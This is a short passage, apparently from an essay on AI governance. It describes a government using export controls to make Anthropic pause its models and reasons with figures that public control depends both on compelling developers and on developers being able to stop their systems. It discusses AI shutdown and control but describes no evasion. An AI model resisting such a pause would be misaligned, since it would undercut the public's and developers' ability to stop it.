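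The government used export controls, the same kind of law it had used against ZTE, and Anthropic's staff paused the models. The public's control over an AI system therefore depends on whether the government can make the developer act and whether the developer can stop the system. If a developer can stop its system in 99 cases out of 100, but the government can make the developer act in time in only 70, the government will succeed in about 69. Better switches could raise that figure only to 70. If the government could not make a developer obey, it would have to seize the developer's computers, even if the developer's engineers could easily have turned them off.
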